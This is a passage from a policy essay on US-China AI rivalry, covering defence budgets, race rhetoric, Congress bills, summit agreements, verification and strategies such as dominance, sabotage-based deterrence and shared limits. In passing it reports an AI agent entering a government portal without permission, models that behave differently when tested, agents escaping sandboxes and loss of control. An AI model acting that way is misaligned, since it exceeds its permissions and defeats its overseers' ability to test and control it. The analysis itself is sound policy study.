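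China's official defence budget rose by 7% in 2026, to 1.91 trillion yuan (about $277 billion). Defense News' *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%* (2026) notes that it had risen by 7.2% in each of the previous three years. Chinese spending is therefore below Wallace's threshold, while the American request is far above it. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* warns that China reports its spending less openly than many countries, so the true figure could be higher. But hidden spending would change the result only if it were growing much faster than the official budget.

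The American increase is also still a request. About $350 billion of it, including all the money for AI infrastructure, depends on a separate budget bill. Much of the rest has little to do with AI or China. The Pentagon wants to buy more munitions and build a missile shield, and it made the request in the year of a war with Iran. Scharre's conclusion therefore still holds, but it would be in doubt if Congress granted most of the money and China responded with increases of more than 10%.

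Defence spending is a weaker test of an arms race now than it was in 2021. Armies used to pay to develop their own weapons, so an arms race showed up in their budgets. But Anthropic developed Claude mostly with private money, and it was still built into the Maven targeting system. Two countries could build up military AI very quickly through their companies while their defence budgets barely grew.

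Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better than "arms race", and the history of the chip controls supports him. American officials restricted chip exports to protect a lead, Chinese officials took the restrictions as proof that they needed their own chip industry, and American officials now cite that industry as a reason for stricter controls. The two countries are clearly reacting to each other, which meets the other half of Wallace's definition.

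### Race talk and the companies that gain from it

Some researchers think that talk of a race has done much to create one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and to treat foreign researchers as enemies. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of an all-out Chinese drive for superintelligence, and that China could start one in response if the United States rushes to build superintelligence first.

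Companies have reasons to encourage the idea that the two countries are racing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, traces the use of this idea to argue against regulation to the mid-2010s. Lobbyists used it against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Companies have since used the same argument to ask for government help as well as freedom from regulation. OpenAI, for example, described a broad right to train on copyrighted material as a matter of national security.

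*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, calls giving up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down, and going faster makes the country safer, and he disputes all three. The gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which suggests that a few months gained by dropping a rule would soon disappear. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty, and Abiri credits environmental standards with helping to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. The car example is at most suggestive, because emissions rules created a market for electric cars and it isn't obvious what market a safety test for AI models would create. His argument that a lead wouldn't last is stronger, though it would fail if AI research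 started to speed itself up.

The companies have different interests. Nvidia gains by playing down the race, because it wants to sell to China. OpenAI has said that America "can and must win", and wants data centres and energy. Anthropic asks for strict chip controls, which would hurt its Chinese competitors, but also for limits on how fast companies like itself develop AI. Self-interest helps to explain what each company says, but it doesn't make their claims false.

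The main reply to the critics is that it no longer matters who started the race. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) holds that the competition is "unavoidably already underway", so the United States should try to win it. When both sides believe they are racing, they set budgets and export controls accordingly and put pressure on engineers. Scharre gives an example of such pressure from before the AI boom. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft, were rushing to meet a funding deadline and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The developers had skipped the tests because they believed time was short, even though no foreign rival was involved.

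Arbel and Tokson accept that the belief has real effects but draw the opposite conclusion. They call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires, in this case by setting off a security dilemma. The sociologist Edemilson Paraná argues much the same in Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026). Beijing Review is a state magazine, and this account suits China because it makes American restrictions the first move. But Paraná also says that Chinese advances feed American fears, and that escalation can happen even if neither side wants it.

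If they are right, leaders could weaken the race by changing their rhetoric, but only up to a point. China will not stop building chip factories just because an American president stops using the word "dominance". It would want the United States to relax its export controls, and even then it would know that they could return.

### The bills before Congress

Members of both parties in Congress talk about an AI race, so if such talk blocks regulation, the effect should be visible there. Arbel and Tokson quote the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to "outrace" China instead of burdening developers with European-style rules, and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warns that a country behind on AI will be behind everywhere.

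The clearest test of the race argument came in 2025, when supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that America would otherwise lose to China. The House passed the ban as part of a larger bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, Trump issued an order to try to get some of the same result without Congress.

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

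| Proposal | What sets it apart |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start |

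Race talk has not stopped politicians from proposing strict rules, but it may still stop them from passing any. None of the three proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two have none. Any bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, although the Democrats, who swept the November elections, could reintroduce them. Congress has been slow to regulate technology for decades, so its failure to act now is weak evidence that fear of China is stopping it. The order that Trump called off in May is better evidence, because he cited the US lead over China, but he signed a version of it less than two weeks later.

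The same fear makes some regulation easier. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Tang reports that senators want Congress to be able to review licences for selling advanced chips to China. Both measures would seriously restrict large American companies. Rhodium notes that even the case for slowing down American developers now depends on slowing China at the same time. Because of talk of a race, each proposal seems to be judged on whether it would help China, and those that appear to do so usually fail.

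### What other governments seek

Other governments use some of the same language, but they are spending mostly to avoid depending on the United States and China. In 2025 the European Commission said it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI, and France announced about €110 billion in investment pledges. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*). Amazon alone plans to spend several times as much this year. The centres could give European companies and governments somewhere to train and run their own models, but would not put them ahead of American ones.

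The Gulf states want to host data centres that run AI for the world. They have capital and cheap energy, and in May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. But the chips are American, and the rule of November 2026 restored licence requirements for groups of countries that include the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so the US government can still decide how much computing power they get. India, which has far less money, has begun to subsidise computing power for its own researchers and start-ups.

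Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI" for such projects, according to the AI Now Institute. The company gains from them because a government that builds its own data centre to depend less on American cloud companies usually fills it with Nvidia's chips.

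## What rivals have agreed on AI safety and what stands in the way

The United States and China hold talks on AI safety while they compete over chips and models. By early December 2026 they had agreed to keep talking, to set up a channel for warnings about serious incidents, and to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but neither had accepted any limit on the AI it could build.

### From Bletchley to the United Nations

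The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was the first statement on frontier AI to include both China and the United States. Britain invited ministers and company leaders to Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the text. On paper, they accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that the risks cross borders and call for cooperation. They also agreed to identify shared risks, write their own policies and meet again. The declaration has no limits, deadlines or inspections, so a government could build a more dangerous model without breaking it. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries including China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

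On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political promise, and Biden left office two months later. It covers only the decision itself, so either country may still use AI to track submarines, interpret radar warnings or recommend targets. A president could therefore keep formal control while depending on software for nearly all the information about an incoming attack.

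In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and report each year on the evidence without telling governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, due in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Although neither body can bind governments, the United States voted against the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

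On 28 September 2026, China's foreign ministry called for the UN to play a central role in AI governance, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote at about the same time that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Because Washington refuses to negotiate through the UN, direct talks with Beijing matter more.

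### The September summit

Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first session was in New York in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. Expectations were low for the summit that followed in Washington. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

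The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Beijing's version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is almost identical but refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term Beijing's text doesn't use.

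"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the dialogue is not a negotiation about whether to build superintelligence in the usual sense. Beijing's text adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

These texts oblige each side to hold talks and set up a channel, but they don't define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was unclear which events would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November...* (2026).

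A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), links the incident channel to the near-clash over false AI intelligence. American analysts had used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot's output included the false claim that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the New York talks. The timing suggests a link, although the two governments had decided on AI talks in May. The story could have made an incident channel more attractive without being the reason for the dialogue.

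### Shenzhen and after

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not offer to slow AI development, and six days later his government tightened the chip controls.

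Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

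Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this. Beijing may have thought it too vague to announce, or Bessent may have made general remarks sound like a deal.

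His wording also shifted within the interview, from "any military decisions" to "no major military operation" starting without a person. The second version is much weaker, because a president who ordered a bombing campaign like the one against Iran would satisfy it even if software chose every target and fired every missile.

These accounts describe only the leaders' meeting, so it is unclear whether officials also held the AI dialogue session they had planned for November. The next chance to settle the details is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

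### Military and commercial secrets

Armed forces have a good reason to refuse inspections of their AI. To prove that a person approves every strike, an army would have to show how its targeting system works, including which disguises fool it. A state would also have to reveal how its launch orders travel to prove that no AI can launch a nuclear missile, and an attacker would want to know that. Inspectors looked inside missile bases during the Cold War, but they learned little about how to defeat a missile by counting its warheads.

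Armies use commercial models such as Claude, which makes the problem worse. If China could inspect frontier models at Anthropic, it would also learn about American military capability.

Companies also have secrets to protect. A trained model is a set of files that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce and almost nothing to copy. Less than three weeks before the September summit, the American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. Washington is therefore unlikely to ask its companies to give Chinese testers generous access to their best models, since testing a model and distilling it both require asking it a great many questions.

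American companies would give up more than Chinese companies under a rule that gave each side access to the other's models. Anyone can download most of the leading Chinese models, so American officials can already test them without asking Beijing. The best American models are closed, and Chinese officials would need permission to test them thoroughly. China's draft controls on open-weight models could narrow this gap by making Chinese models harder to inspect.

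Each government has suspected that warnings about AI are a trick to help the other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" that would help China, while Chinese state-backed media dismissed similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive as fearmongering to help America. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) also expected the talks to come with tighter American controls, as happened in November. According to Huxiu, the American trade representative had kept chip controls off the agenda. Excluding them made the talks easier to start, but they are the American policy that most makes China distrust American intentions.

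### What each government means by safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in official use it includes the security of the Communist Party's rule. China's national standard for generative AI lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and later groups include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and unreliable answers. The standard's requirement that models refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions therefore counts as a safety test in China.

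This gives Beijing a reason to want agreements on "misuse" that Washington could not accept. If an American chatbot helped a dissident write leaflets about the Tiananmen massacre, a Chinese official could reasonably call this an incident under China's own rules, while an American official would think the chatbot was working properly.

China calls some of its censorship "safety", but it also uses the term for dangers that worry American developers. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of control and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

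The American definition of AI safety has changed with the administration. Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and also covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. Trump revoked it. In June 2025 his Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on issues such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and foreign AI. In July Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. That order has a political purpose, as does the Chinese standard restricting what chatbots may tell the public, but it applies only to what agencies buy.

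In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested DeepSeek's models for security and for how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. A model that repeats Beijing's account of Taiwan would score badly on that test and well on China's. The two governments therefore could not simply accept each other's safety certificates, and any shared test would have to leave out politics.

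Negotiators can partly avoid this dispute by naming specific dangers, such as instructions for growing a dangerous virus or an AI agent that escapes from its test environment. The two governments mean different things by "safe AI", but they understand these dangers in much the same way.

### What inspectors could count

Verification is the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. Its difficulty depends on what the agreement is about.

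| Subject of a promise | What outsiders can check now | What they would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | Sales records, export licences and estimates of factory output | Smuggled chips and some of China's own production |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power lines and cooling equipment | Small sites, and the work the chips are doing |
| A model's abilities | Tests of released models | Models that a company or army keeps to itself |
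| Algorithms | Published papers and leaks | Methods that a company keeps secret |
| Use of a model | Very little | Whether a person really made each decision |

Chips and data centres are the easiest to check because large training runs need so many of them. Suppose that a developer uses 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, for 100 days, and gets 40% of their full speed. The run then takes

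100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is above 10²⁶, the level at which Biden's order required developers to report. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site uses 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Foreign governments could see such a site with satellites.

A developer could hide 1,000 chips, which would use 1.4 megawatts, in an ordinary warehouse. The same training run would take 27 years there, so at first the small site hardly matters. But better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given result. If that number falls by a factor of three each year, after four years the hidden site could produce an equally good model in about four months. A developer might also spread a large run over many small sites.

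Counting chips does not show whether they are being used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or plan air strikes. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, an AI researcher, proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat short parts of the run to check that the log was accurate. They could do this without taking away the finished model, but they would need to know where nearly all the advanced chips were and have access to military data centres, where a country could otherwise do forbidden training.

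No agreement between the United States and China provides for anything like this. Each government mainly checks the companies under its own authority. Under Trump's June order, American developers can choose to share certain new models with the government before release, and Chinese regulators review public chatbots before companies launch them. American export licences give Washington some information about chips abroad, but the suspected diversion through Megaspeed shows that this information can be incomplete. Intelligence agencies provide some of what is missing, though a government that detects a violation through them may not want to reveal how it did so.

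Promises about human control are harder still to verify. An armed drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that does not. An army could let foreign officers inspect the approval step, then switch it off with a software update the next day. The pledge Bessent reported therefore depends on each side having its own reasons to keep it.

### Agreements from easiest to hardest

The United States and China could probably agree most easily to notify each other of serious AI incidents, because doing so helps both even while they compete. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. If an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation, and China would benefit from it whether it was ahead or behind in AI.

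At a Brookings event in October, Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing", in which each side would give limited information about a few worrying incidents, including ones already in the news (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). This would avoid a long negotiation over what each side must disclose. The governments would still have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report, because officials who received a call about every incident would soon stop paying attention. Huxiu cites a British think tank that counted 306 cases of AI escaping control in July, about ten a day.

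Embarrassment may be a bigger problem than the threshold for reporting. A government that reports an incident admits that one of its companies lost control of a model, and may reveal what the model can do. A channel also works only if the other side answers. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government may show its anger by refusing to use a channel during a crisis, when the channel is most useful.

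Keeping dangerous tools from terrorists is harder, although both governments want it. Bessent has named the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as a possible subject for the dialogue. The two countries could agree that no company should release a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, and each could test the other's released models to check. But while a company can add safeguards to a closed model at any time, it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Strict rules would therefore burden Chinese developers more, and Beijing might see the rules as an attempt to remove cheap competitors.

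Neither government gains by letting software start a nuclear war by mistake, so the Lima promise on nuclear command mostly commits them to what both would want to do anyway. They could go further and agree never to rely on an AI system alone for warning of an attack. But neither could check that the other was complying without seeing its warning system. Each would also be tempted to break the agreement if it feared a strike on its leaders, as the Soviet Union did when it built its Dead Hand retaliation system.

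Test methods are an easy subject for rivals to discuss as long as the exchange stays technical. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks technical exchanges could improve safety without binding limits. His examples are how to measure the risk of losing control of AI and how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. He also wants the two sides to discuss "sandboxes", isolated computers designed to keep an AI agent from escaping. An agent that escapes in one country can do damage in the other, so each has some interest in the other having good sandboxes.

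Some safety research makes AI more powerful. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it helped turn language models into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. A method that made AI agents reliably follow orders would also be useful to an army. Even a safety test can reveal sensitive information, since a good set of questions about biological weapons shows which steps in making them are difficult.

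Sharing a way to detect faults helps a rival less than sharing a way to fix them. A rival that learns its model deceives testers, for example, still has to work out how to stop it. The distinction is imperfect because a developer can train against a test, and in Gan's model developers use part of any gain in safety to go faster. Fewer accidents still seem to justify sharing sandboxes and basic warnings. The case for sharing methods of training more obedient agents is less clear for a government that fears its rival's army.

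Limits on capability are by far the hardest to agree on. They would restrict the models that each country hopes to use for military or economic advantage, and a government has reason to accept them only if it fears a disaster enough and trusts its rival to hold back too. American companies have begun to propose limits, but neither government has accepted one. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at the same Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework, and he replied, "The short answer is no." He thinks the two sides see the risks too differently and lack the data that such negotiations need.

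The form of a limit would also determine who gained from it. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. A common ceiling on performance would let China close most of that gap and stop the United States from using its much greater computing power to widen it again. A freeze on each country's computing power would preserve the American advantage. Chinese leaders would probably prefer the ceiling, and American leaders the freeze.

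Computing power is easier to verify, but a limit on it would have to fall as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit that worked in 2027 would be 81 times too high by 2031.

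## The case for dominance, for deterrence and for shared limits

A government that expects superintelligence can try to build it first, threaten to disable any rival's attempt, or agree with its rivals to hold back. Most published arguments are about what the United States should do, and each includes a guess about how China would respond.

### Winning first and bargaining afterwards

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the case for dominance in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects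 superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, each year's lead in AI would equal at least ten years of ordinary weapons development. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough to disarm even a nuclear power, but Fearon doubts this.

The lead is also supposed to make AI safer. A country that is two years ahead, unlike one that is two months ahead, can give up part of its lead, for example by stopping for six months at a dangerous point or by moving much of its computing power to safety research. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

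Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an earlier treaty "fanciful". The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A ban on all nuclear weapons would be fragile, because the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. A treaty against superintelligence would be just as fragile if a lead of a few months in AI were decisive.

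Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar plan, which he called an "entente", in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep key inputs from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that joined. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and left democracies with no serious rival.

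### Whether the lead would last and what it would buy

The race models give this argument some support, since a bigger lead makes the leader more careful in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But several competing companies hold America's lead, and a two-year lead over China doesn't help one of them slow down if another is two months behind. The government would have to slow them all down together.

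Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would. They find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its developers intended. In September 2026, while AI executives were calling for a slowdown, Trump insisted, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." His June order on testing shows that the administration responds to some dangers, but compliance is voluntary.

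Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one arrives. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need powerful models to study, and that such models may eventually do much of the safety research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be partly true. But a test that finds a model dangerous is useful only if the developer can then stop, and a race makes stopping difficult. Legislation and public debate also don't get much faster when models improve.

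The lead would be hard to protect from spies, as Aschenbrenner himself stresses. He thinks someone could explain the key training methods in an hour-long call, and that in 2024 China could easily have got into American laboratories. If China stole a model able to do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level withstands the best-resourced states. They put AI companies at level two or three in 2025, and thought a few months of quick fixes would not get the companies to level four.

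*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, points out that perfect security would give China more reason to attack, because it could no longer keep up by stealing American research. Moving the work to a few heavily guarded sites also makes an attack easier, because there are fewer targets to hit.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and each weakens the case for racing. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing either. The United States might hide its progress, but a project on that scale would use too much electricity and too many chips to stay secret. Or China might think it could still win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety. They cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly turned to military conflict,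 though the game is weak evidence of how likely a war is, because people take risks in games that they would not take in office.

The deal that Aschenbrenner would offer China also comes too late to reassure it, because America would promise not to interfere when it no longer needed China's agreement. Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" makes this worse. China's Communist Party has spent decades trying to avoid the fate of the Soviet party, so the phrase sounds to the party like a plan for its removal. America could make its promise more believable by leaving China's nuclear deterrent intact, but it would then give up the decisive advantage it had raced to get.

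In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the entente strategy is against America's security interests, regardless of its ethics. That seems right if the contest is as close as it looked in late 2026, when the best Chinese models were a few per cent behind on benchmarks. The case for dominance is stronger if strict chip controls can create a lead of years, but it still depends on having a government that would use that lead to make AI safer.

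### If a democracy won

Supporters of dominance want a democracy to win because they fear what a dictator would do with superintelligence. Aschenbrenner describes AI soldiers and police that obey a single leader perfectly, so that no coup or revolt could remove him. This risk also applies to a democracy, since an American president could command the same forces.

Katzke and Futerman apply the assumption of a decisive advantage to domestic politics. AI that could defeat any foreign army could also defeat everyone else in its own country. A single company, project leader or part of the security services might control it, and democracy would then depend on their goodwill. The coup scenarios that Davidson and colleagues describe require far less powerful AI.

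Aschenbrenner hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", who divided power among Congress, the president and the courts. Those institutions need time and information, and they would have little of either in a secret race. To keep Chinese spies out of the project, the government would also have to keep out journalists, most members of Congress and the public. The secrecy that protected the project's lead would therefore make it harder for anyone to notice if its leaders abused that lead.

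Developers could build AI that refuses unconstitutional orders, as soldiers should. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any institution could effectively limit so much power, and think the best outcome might be "enlightened despotism". Their argument depends on how large an advantage the best AI gives its owner. If the advantage were modest, other companies, the courts and the opposition could defend themselves with AI nearly as good.

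Amodei has become more openly worried about this, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he calls it "deeply unclear" whether our political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs objects that he still divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and would strengthen an American military under a president the magazine considers dangerous. The article is a polemic, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports a narrower version of its complaint.

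### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to stop a bid for dominance before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now runs Meta's AI work. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project because the rival could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else.

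A threatened state could therefore spy on the project, secretly interfere with it, openly attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. When all sides know this, none dares to bid for dominance. The authors call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. The rest of their strategy is to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to compete by adopting AI and making chips at home.

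They object to the other two strategies. A "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would be visible to satellites, and many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking.

They also fear that a race would lead governments to accept too much risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that anything above a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere would be too high. The 15% risk of disaster in Roussel and colleagues' model is 50,000 times that limit.

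Deterrence works only if each side can see roughly what the other is building. Large data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to tell what work is being done inside them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make progress without the largest sites, so the threat of sabotage could slow AI down but not stop it for good. There is also no obvious point at which to act. A missile launch is a clear event, but if a new model did slightly more of the work of developing its successor than the previous model had, the change could go unnoticed or alarm a rival for no reason.

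The threat also has to be believable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can't easily protect a huge data centre. Putting one underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. That sum is less daunting given what American companies now spend on data centres, but the delay would still matter. Software may be easier to protect, since developers can use their own AI to find and fix weaknesses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wartime few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target. If secret methods stopped working, a state would have only missiles left. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

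Sabotage would probably also have to continue for years. If each successful attack set a project back by three months, the attacker would need four a year to stop it from advancing, and the developer would learn from each one.

Finally, the conflict has to stay limited. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments tell each other how they would respond to different provocations, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. This last idea is based on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules, so that nobody attacked a data centre that was only answering customers' questions.

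Their preference for covert methods is in tension with deterrence. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps hide interference and avoid a diplomatic crisis. But a government can't be deterred by an attack it mistakes for a bug. And if it expects hidden attacks, it may blame a real bug on its rival and retaliate.

There is little evidence so far for the claim that MAIM is already the default. As AI took over more of the research at American companies in 2026, China's known responses were to train on American models, make more of its own chips and agree to talks. China may also have tried sabotage undetected. But a threat can deter Washington only if Washington knows about it, and American companies have not behaved as if they feared one.

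Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence. A standoff could give researchers and governments more time, and cooperation could help them use it well. But they worry that each side would train its AI to seek power over the other, which might make the AI harder for anyone to control. They can't say whether nuclear war would be more likely under deterrence or in a race. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves don't expect the standoff to last for decades, so at best it would provide time to agree on something else.

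### The case against racing at all

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of those who want to race, but argue that these assumptions make a race foolish. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have reason to attack before it is finished. The AI would also have to improve extremely fast to keep others from catching up. That would leave little time to learn how to control it, and its owners could lose control of a system stronger than any army.

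A government might still race if it feared its rival enough. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence. They consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction and think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, so they build theirs. If inspections and intelligence gathering reduced that 20% to 5%, the same leaders would do better to hold back. Verification doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it makes cheating less likely than losing control. But leaders who put the risk of losing control at only 1% would need far better verification, so an agreement depends on persuading them of the danger as well as on inspecting data centres.

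Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs as their argument proceeds. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| What a country gets if | The case for racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting a decisive advantage | After counting the gains from cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
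| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

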